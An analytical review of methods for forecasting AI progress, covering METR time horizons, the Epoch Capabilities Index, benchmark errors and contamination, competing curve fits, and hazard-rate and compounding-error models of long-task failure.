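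Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a model's time horizon could rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes without the model improving very much.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score and provides a check that does not rely on estimates of how long tasks take. The score also has no 100% cap, because harder benchmarks can replace those that models have mastered.

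It sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Three models spaced almost evenly in time show the change. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The leading score therefore rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by 24.7 in the next 21. (The contrast is smaller than Epoch's 90% because the first period already includes some of the faster months.)

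The ECI has climbed steadily since then. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data to September 2026, puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, about the same as the earlier estimate. A forecaster extending the index should therefore use the slope since 2024, but there is no sign in the index that the slope is still getting steeper.

Naam reports a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. Before April 2024 the index rose by about 8 points a year, which would mean a doubling every seven or eight months. Both doubling times are close to what METR found directly. This makes it less likely that the bend is a quirk of METR's tasks, though the evidence is not fully independent because the rule comes from METR's models.

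The agreement covers a fairly narrow kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their training and a program can check the answers. Progress had not accelerated in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that gives models no external tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Mother Jones's *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a similarly narrow finding in METR's redacted November report on Anthropic, that progress on well-specified tests is roughly twice as fast as in earlier years.

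### Single benchmarks

Scores on individual benchmarks are much less regular than the ECI, and those on a new benchmark are a poor guide to the next year's scores. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted that the best models solved about 10% of it at the start of 2025 and about 25% later that year. They also reported a rise from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields.

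Scores on FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, then rose much faster. When Epoch AI released the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version. It then solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Extending the first year's scores on the wider benchmark in a straight line, at 15 percentage points a year, would have given a saturation date around 2030.

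ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

On the day of that last result, the foundation also recorded a score of 99.9% for the same model with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages the information available to it. The lower score, 62.7%, came from the harness that the foundation uses for every developer's models, and the higher one came from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed. Comparing 30% in July with 99.9% in September would therefore count the change of harness as two months of progress. The 62.7% score is comparable with the July score and is still more than double it.

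SWE-bench Verified shows that errors in a benchmark can distort a trend. It asks models to fix real problems in open-source software and checks each fix with automatic tests. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

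Faulty tests lower a model's score, while remembering the answers can raise it. The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI examined, which it chose because models kept failing them, and amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that wrote correct fixes for every problem could therefore score well below 100%, and a forecaster might mistake the resulting plateau for a limit of AI.

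Such faults are common in difficult benchmarks, perhaps because few people can check the answers. The corrected version of Epoch AI's FrontierMath addresses errors in 42% of the problems. METR removed or revised 68 of its original 170 tasks (40%). Faults distort measurements of very high reliability even more. METR explains in its note that if 2% of tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and the method would give every model a 99% horizon of zero.

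Benchmarks also tend to appear just before models make progress on them. According to METR's note, developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. Few people build benchmarks from tasks that will stay out of reach for a decade, because the results would be uninformative. A collection of successful benchmarks will therefore make rapid progress look more widespread than it is.

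### Other kinds of task

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR applied its method to nine existing benchmarks to check whether its trend holds outside its own tasks. Few of these benchmarks had a result for every model on every problem. Where METR had only an overall score, it assumed that difficulty rises with task length as it does on the software suite, and worked out which horizon would produce that score. The estimate for any one benchmark is therefore rough.

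| Kind of task | 50% horizon, as of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubles every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driver-assistance system | Measured in a different way | Doubles about every 20 months |

At one doubling every four months, a gap of 40 to 100 times takes about two years to close, which matches METR's finding that computer use runs about two years behind software. Inaccurate mouse clicks may also explain part of the gap. The developers of OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures they examined to such clicks. METR cautions that this may not explain the similar weakness on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying structure.

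METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. This supports extending the trend, but almost all of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which leave out most of the economy. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the benchmarks mostly do not test. Physical work is further behind. In its note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

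For some tasks, the horizon may not be a meaningful measure. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because video length has little effect on accuracy. A question about a long film may depend on only a few moments in it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the time humans took on a question predicted whether weaker models would fail it, but this relationship nearly disappeared as the best models approached the top score.

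A similar failure on SWE-Lancer is harder to explain, because SWE-Lancer is a software benchmark. It consists of real freelance jobs with the prices clients paid, and higher-priced jobs should generally take longer. Yet the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to price. METR had expected SWE-Lancer to behave like other realistic software tests, and its January 2026 note still had no explanation for the difference.

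## Whether the data can tell one curve from another

METR fits a straight line to its horizons, but other curves also fit the same data. Researchers and forum writers have used sigmoids, hyperbolas and splines, which are flexible curves that follow the data instead of a formula chosen in advance. Most of these reanalyses find similar rates of past growth, but their forecasts differ, sometimes by many years.

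### A sigmoid that should have flattened by now

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that the data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. METR had tried a sigmoid too, and reported that its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues took 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted this curve to their 50% horizons:

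horizon = γ · σ(δ1 · date + δ2)

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, γ is the ceiling, and the two δ terms set how steeply the curve rises and when. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The leading models of mid-2025 had horizons of 1.5 to 2 hours, so this curve should level off at 3 to 4 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as the last model in the data, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old task suite. That estimate alone was weak evidence against the ceiling, because its confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, as a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out. But three months later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the lower bound of its interval, 5 hours, was above the ceiling.

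The curve flattened too early partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured its errors. They minimised the squared error in minutes, while METR minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, missing a two-hour horizon by 20 minutes adds 400 to the total, while predicting eight minutes for GPT-4 instead of four adds only 16. The last few models therefore largely determine the fit, and the earlier years of exponential growth barely affect it. By this measure, the typical error was about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and about 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair, since METR fitted its curve to minimise a different error.

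The paper's second model treats progress as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ1 · base · (1 + γ2 · reasoning)

"Base" is what a language model can do without reasoning. "Reasoning" is the gain from training it to work through a problem in writing before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Each follows its own sigmoid. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

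Later AI models can test that. A sigmoid at its midpoint can at most double, and base ability was well past its midpoint. METR's trend line, with its seven-month doubling time, put the leading time horizon at about 5 hours in July 2026, so the sigmoid model implies a plateau at about 10 hours, or a bit more if base ability still had room to grow. Opus 4.6 had already passed that level in February. By September, when the flattening should have begun to show, GPT-6 Astra was finishing tasks that take people about a working week. METR changed its tasks in between, but that can hardly explain a gap of this size.

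The dates were wrong, but that is much weaker evidence about whether a plateau will ever come. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, not to make a rigorous one of their own. A sigmoid refitted to the newer models, with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point, will look like a good fit again.

### Four curves, one past

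Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted several curve shapes using the same statistical method, which makes the comparison fairer. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Each AI gets an ability score, like a student, and each task gets a difficulty score, like an exam question. In the model, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a random term, because two tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty.

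Moss then modeled the growth of ability over time in four ways. The four models' scores for predicting held-out data differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as a tie. The table gives the average predicted dates at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years. The AI Futures Project associates the 125-year horizon with an automated coder.

| Ability over time | What the horizon does | One month | 125 years |
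|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Grows exponentially | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | Grows superexponentially, as fitted | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | Grows superexponentially | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

(The month here seems to be a calendar month of some 730 hours, since a working month of 167 hours would give earlier dates at the fitted pace.)

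The three growing curves give dates within 10 months of each other for a one-month horizon, but 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. Even at 125 years, the 95% intervals for the linear and quadratic versions overlap, from June 2031 to March 2032. Choosing between them requires beliefs about AI that METR's data don't supply. Moss also tried a curve that rises to infinity on a specific date. The estimated date hardly moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contain almost no information about it.

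A METR researcher replied that the group has data back to 2019, and guessed that only the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. But when Moss refitted all four curves to the longer series, their scores were even closer together. Including the older models adds a kink in 2024 that no single smooth curve fits well.

There is little dispute about the pace so far. The linear version gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, which is close to METR's own figure.

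Moss also claimed that METR overstates the 80% horizon by roughly a factor of ten, but this claim has held up less well. Moss argued that METR was reporting the horizon for tasks of average difficulty, when people need the horizon for randomly chosen tasks. Suppose an AI solves one-hour tasks of average difficulty 80% of the time, easy ones 95% of the time and hard ones 30% of the time. If half of one-hour tasks are easy and half are hard, it solves a random one about 62% of the time. Hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones can raise it, because no success rate exceeds 100%.

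METR's researchers answered that their curve already includes the spread, because they fit it to every attempt on every task of a given length. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR measures only average tasks, but still did not accept METR's figure as the right one for random tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimates were 110 minutes (Moss, average task), 42 minutes (METR) and 5 minutes (Moss, random task). A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's random-task figure was too low because it counts error in METR's rough guesses of human time as real variation in difficulty. That seems the most likely explanation, though nobody has settled the question. Under Moss's curves, moving from average to random tasks delays the date when AI reaches a one-month horizon at 80% success by 11 to 20 months.

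### One parameter, more than a decade

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model reduces the choice of curve to a single number, d, which is the difficulty of each doubling of the horizon relative to the one before. Growth is exponential if d is 1, superexponential if it is below 1, and slower than exponential if it is above 1. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that, with the default settings, raising d from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast date of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With a second set of parameters, chosen to match a 2027 scenario, raising d from 0.85 to 1 moves the date from December 2027 to November 2034.

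A simplified calculation shows why so small a change matters. If the next doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, then n doublings take

T · (1 − d^n) / (1 − d) months

or simply T · n when d is 1. Going from 16 hours to 125 working years of 2,000 hours each takes about 14 doublings. Starting at four months per doubling, the results are:

| d | 14 doublings | Infinitely many doublings |
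|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 months | Never |
| 0.92 | 34 months | 50 months |
| 0.85 | 24 months | 27 months |

The gap grows with every further doubling a forecast needs, and superintelligence lies well beyond an automated coder.

Past data can't determine d precisely. If a doubling takes four months, the next one would be only about ten days shorter with d at 0.92 than with d at 1. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 moved by twice that when the group changed its tasks. The longer record is ambiguous too. Seven doublings at d = 0.92 would cut a doubling time of 7 months to 3.9, which is close to what happened between GPT-4 and the models of 2026. But a single switch around 2024 from one steady exponential to a faster one would produce much the same record, and d would then be 1 from here on. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which has climbed at a steady rate since 2024, fits the single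 switch better.

The measurements don't determine d, so the AI Futures Project favours a value below 1 on the ground that an AI able to do any human task would have an infinite horizon. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* objects that this treats long tasks as merely difficult. If AI fails them because each step carries some chance of a fatal error, even a very capable system has a finite horizon. The post also warns that horizons measured on future test suites could rise faster than ability, because longer tasks are much easier to write than harder ones, and new long tasks may therefore be easy for their length.

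Early tests of the superexponential curve show how easily one model's result can mislead. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The superexponential line in *AI 2027* reached four hours at the end of that year, and a commenter called the GPT-5 result strong evidence against the curve. The line did miss its date, since Opus 4.5 had a horizon of only 27 minutes that November. But Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in the first half of 2026, so the line was off by only months.

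### Horizons relative to people

Another argument for faster-than-exponential growth starts from the observation that people fail long tasks too. METR measures the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to 50%, whether or not a person would do better at that length. One could instead measure the length at which people start to outperform the AI.

Using METR's formula for both, the AI's log-odds of success are α − β·log2(t), and a person's are αh − βh·log2(t). The two are equal when

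log2(t) = (α − αh) / (β − βh)

AI does better on short tasks, so α is larger than αh, but its success falls off faster as tasks get longer, so β is larger than βh. If β falls towards βh, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point goes to infinity on a finite date, which is hyperbolic growth. This doesn't conflict with METR's finding that an exponential fits better than a hyperbola, because METR was fitting the ordinary horizon, which advocates of the human-relative measure agree is probably exponential.

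The available data can't support this idea, though it is reasonable, since a fixed 50% standard becomes odd for tasks that few people finish. For Claude Opus 4.5, the crossing point is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The same calculation gives 36 minutes if people with better incentives would have done about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. Defenders of the measure don't take the larger figure literally, and point out that the estimated date of catching up moves much less, from early to late 2026. But the human side of the comparison is weak, because METR's human times are closer to a newcomer's than to an expert's.

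There is also reason to doubt that β is drifting down. In its March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR tested whether each AI needs its own slope. A model with a single slope shared by all AIs predicted held-out tasks better than any alternative tried. If the slope is shared, β − βh stays constant, and the crossing point grows exponentially as α rises but never becomes infinite. Recent AIs do have shallow fitted slopes, but much of that comes from occasional failures on very easy tasks.

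### When ten times as long is not ten times the step

All the approaches so far assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption in October 2026 using 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They started from the version with a single slope and replaced the logarithm of human time with a function of it:

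log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·f(log2(t))

The ability α differs between AIs, while β and f are the same for all. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI, using a spline that can bend but never fall. METR's straight line is the special case in which f doesn't bend. METR had written in January that some kind of spline would be better than its logistic curve, but had kept the logistic partly because it was easy to understand. When METR did try splines, it fitted a separate one for each AI and saw no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian think their spline did better because all the AIs share it, so every AI's results help to determine its shape.

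Their second model gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the value that f predicts, and accounts for similarities between tasks from the same family. It also handles repeated attempts more carefully. If attempts were independent, an AI should pass all or fail all of its attempts on a given task about 60% of the time. In METR's data this happens 83% of the time, so eight attempts on one task provide much less information than eight independent results would.

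In both models, f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 20 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes 4 minutes. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

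To test whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, hid one group at a time, and predicted the hidden results from the rest. Both spline models beat the straight line on all 12 measures used to score the predictions. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For most individual AIs the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest ones the three models nearly coincide.

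This criticism concerns the units on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth over time, which they call "entirely empirical", because none of these models is fitted using release dates. In METR's favor, they also found that ignoring hours and plotting each AI's ability score α, suitably rescaled, gives almost the same chart as METR's. METR's chart matches this one more closely than it matches Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons. METR's straight-line fit uses an AI's results at every task length, so it smooths over the flat stretch and ends up tracking general ability.

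The speed-up of 2024 probably did not come only from models crossing the easy stretch, since ability scores calculated without using hours follow the same path. Forecasters still have trouble converting future ability back into hours, because METR's tasks in this data end at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer ones should continue the straight line. If difficulty stays flat between week-long and month-long tasks, the horizon will jump from a week to a month with little real progress. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon will stall while AI keeps improving at the same rate. A forecast of month-long projects depends on which of these is true, and nobody can check without month-long tasks.

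In other kinds of work, human time may predict very little about AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak link between the two on labour market tasks evaluated by workers. In its own comparison of domains, METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if, for most models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. On METR's software tasks, the average increase is about 82%.

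### Levels move, slopes mostly don't

The height of the curve is much less certain than its slope. METR's March 2026 note shows this with Claude Opus 4.6, which was so near the top of the task suite that modelling choices affected its estimate more than any other AI's.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Treating every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
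| Correcting for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks that METR has published | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving out published tasks and correcting for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The 9-hour figure is the strangest, because it comes from crediting Opus 4.6 with better results than it had. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

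Leaving out published tasks could test for cheating, since a developer might have trained on them. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. The drop in Opus 4.6's horizon came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning optimisation tasks, at which the model seems to be unusually good. METR concludes that a few tasks can substantially change a leading model's horizon, and that the selection of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

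The noise correction addresses errors in the estimated task lengths. About 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of METR's guesses fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest tend to be ones whose times were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. That extrapolation is shaky, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A cruder check, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

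Even the lowest figure in the table changes the trend only modestly. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, horizons doubled every 4.6 months from GPT-4 onwards. If its horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, they doubled every 5.4 months. According to another commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, many curves besides the logistic fit the relation between task length and success, and the exponential trend appears with all of them.

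ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis supports the same conclusion, since doubling times changed by less than 10%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The possible systematic error of a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling it would move a forecast by about five months, whereas the value of d can move it by a decade or more. An error that grows with task length would matter more, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test for one.

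These checks support the slope over the period METR has measured. They can't show that it will continue.

### S-curves on top of S-curves

People who expect exponential growth to continue usually reply to the sigmoid argument that each technique levels off, but a new one arrives before the old one is exhausted, so the sum of many S-curves can look like a steady exponential. Suppose each new technique multiplies the horizon by eight over 21 months and then stops helping. If a new one starts every 21 months, the horizon doubles every seven months on average for as long as new techniques keep arriving. If the gap between techniques widens to 42 months, the average doubling time rises to 14 months.

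Ge and colleagues largely accept this account of the past. They suggest that scaling up data and model size drove growth until about 2023, and that reasoning took over as those gains became too expensive. They see METR's extrapolation as, in effect, a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming, which the past decade makes plausible but not certain.

They also prove that if overall ability is the product of a fixed set of evenly spaced sigmoids, one for each technique, it grows exponentially at first, but the growth rate drops each time a sigmoid levels off. With four techniques, growth in the logarithm falls from four units to three, two, one and finally zero. Growth from a fixed set therefore slows well before it stops. METR's series instead sped up in 2024, so something new must have been added, and reasoning is the obvious candidate.

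Both sides can explain the same past, so the useful evidence is where their predictions differ. If growth depends on a series of breakthroughs, it should come in waves, with a lull whenever one technique is running out and the next isn't ready. Measuring each technique separately would show this earlier than the combined horizon would. For example, researchers could track the same models with reasoning switched on and off, or the gain from each tenfold increase in spending on reinforcement learning. If the gains from every known technique were flattening while the total kept rising on schedule, that would be good evidence that new techniques were taking over from old ones. If the total flattened too, the sigmoid forecast would have had the right shape, with only the date wrong.

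A lull in progress would have to last a while before anyone could be sure of it. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours, about 2.5 doublings above the estimate of 12 hours. With intervals that wide and a doubling every four months, leading models could stop improving for about ten months before the horizon predicted by the trend rose above the upper end of the interval. The suite would also need enough very long tasks, because otherwise progress would appear to plateau when models reached the top of the scale.

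Data from unreleased models can show a change in the trend earlier. Zvi grants that someone looking only at public models could see one step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, which is about what a single new S-curve would produce. METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 included three newer internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research.

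This counts against a plateau in 2026, at least at one company. But a year of faster growth could be the steep part of another S-curve, in which AI assistance speeds up research until the work people still have to do limits the pace. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks of that kind, but according to Zvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of them, so outsiders can't check how well supported that finding is.

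## Why longer software work may be harder than its length suggests

METR's data stop at tasks of about 30 hours, so extending the trend to month-long projects requires some idea of why AI fails at long tasks. One explanation is that small mistakes accumulate. Another is that large software projects require skills that short tasks never test.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of getting through n steps is then p^n. An agent that is right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing about 693.

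The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew a more hopeful lesson from the same arithmetic. They write the number of steps at which success falls to a given rate s as

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles H. If successive models went from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75% accuracy per step, they would seem to barely improve on a test of single steps, but H would rise from 69 steps to 138 to 277. Scores on short benchmarks can therefore flatten while time horizons keep growing exponentially.

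Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working month takes 3.4 doublings, which under the formula would require the error rate to fall to about a tenth of its present level. This calculation is not evidence that the error rate will fall that far.

The weakest assumption is that every mistake makes the whole task fail. Programmers make mistakes all the time and fix most of them when the program crashes or a test fails. Success on a long task therefore depends on the rate of uncaught mistakes, which can be far lower than the overall mistake rate.

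### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

Real software tasks don't come with a list of steps to count, so Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured tasks by how long a person would need to do them. He proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a fatal error is the same for each minute a person would need, however far the agent has got. The success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life.

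This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work may not be able to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord calculated that if the horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If they double every four months, the delay would be about two years.

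METR's measured 80% horizons average about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is shorter than a constant hazard predicts. People don't fit the constant-hazard model either. In METR's data, they completed about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant hazard implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. People may recover from mistakes better than AI does, but Ord notes that a group of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern even if each had a constant hazard.

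Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change as a task goes on. With h as the 50% horizon and t as the task's human time, it can be written as

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The hazard stays constant during a task if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, and it was below 1 for every model he tested. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but κ did not clearly fall towards the human value. Based on this evidence, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

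The choice of curve makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon. The table applies each formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| Curve | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 100-hour tasks | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (κ = 1) | 93% | 0.1% | 9 minutes |
| Falling hazard (κ = 0.6, typical of AI according to Ord) | 84% | 6% | 31 seconds |
| Falling hazard (κ = 0.37, as for people) | 74% | 20% | 0.4 seconds |
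| METR's logistic curve (β = 0.6) | 88% | 12% | 3 minutes |

A falling hazard means higher success rates on very long tasks, and lower ones on short tasks, than a constant hazard would give. But the last column is hard to take literally, since people who can do ten hours' work don't fail one in a hundred half-second tasks. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fitted METR's data about equally well, with each fitting better for seven models. He estimates that telling them apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 tasks, and METR has 228.

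A deeper problem with inferring hazards from these curves is that each point on a curve comes from different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a constant 50% risk of failure in each hour, and half are easy, with a constant 10% risk. An agent would complete 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. The risk would seem to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, although it never changed within any task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of METR's or Hamilton's form can rule out a hazard that rises during a task, however good the data.

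Repeated attempts at the same task give more information about how the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, completing a two-hour task twice in a row is as hard as completing one four-hour task of the same kind, since the agent has to avoid failure for four hours either way. The four-hour task is easier if the hazard falls during a task, because its last two hours are then safer than a fresh start, and harder if the hazard rises.

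Zhao used METR's records of individual attempts to compare the chance of succeeding twice on a task with the chance of succeeding once on a longer task. For the strongest models, the two chances were typically equal when the longer task was only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Doubling a task's length therefore lowered these models' chance of success more than requiring them to do the task twice. Either the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, perhaps because early mistakes cause later ones, or each human hour of work in a longer task is harder for AI. The second explanation is what people mean when they say that long projects are harder than their length suggests.

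The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The comparison depends on attempts at the same task being independent and on long tasks being as varied in difficulty as short ones, and METR's data can't verify either. On METR's older task suite, the comparison counted against a constant or falling hazard for all five of the strongest models. On the newer suite, it did so for none of ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed. The work is a preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao checked the proofs. The negative result, that METR's curves don't show AI becoming less likely to fail as a task goes on, is better supported because it follows from standard statistics.

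### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues examined how models perform at each step of a task. They gave the models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is a failure to carry out a known procedure.

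Nearly all the tested models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, got the first step right almost every time. Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, even though the smaller ones could already do a single step. The best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. A constant accuracy of 99% per step would have kept that chance at about 50% or higher through turn 69, so accuracy per step was falling as the task went on. Wrong totals carried over from earlier steps didn't cause this drop, because a step counted as right if the model added correctly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

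To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, smaller models still did worse than at the start, which shows that length alone hurt them. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell for all of these models, including the largest. The researchers suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

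Reasoning models didn't have this problem. Those in the Qwen3 family were no less accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed rather than to continue the text, or because the record left out their earlier reasoning, so they approached each turn afresh. Hiding older turns from ordinary models also helped. Telling models to check their own work helped less, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

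Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six numbers with 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, could add 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make one mistake in about 9,750 steps and Claude one in about 1,900. Both would then be right on more than 99.9% of steps, so a test of single steps would hardly distinguish them.

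Adding numbers is very different from developing software, and an agent with a terminal would do the whole sum with a short script. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well at their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient. They also reviewed another group's records of failed attempts at more realistic tasks and judged that mistakes had led to further mistakes in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a text-based household game. These estimates are rough because it is often a matter of opinion which step was wrong.

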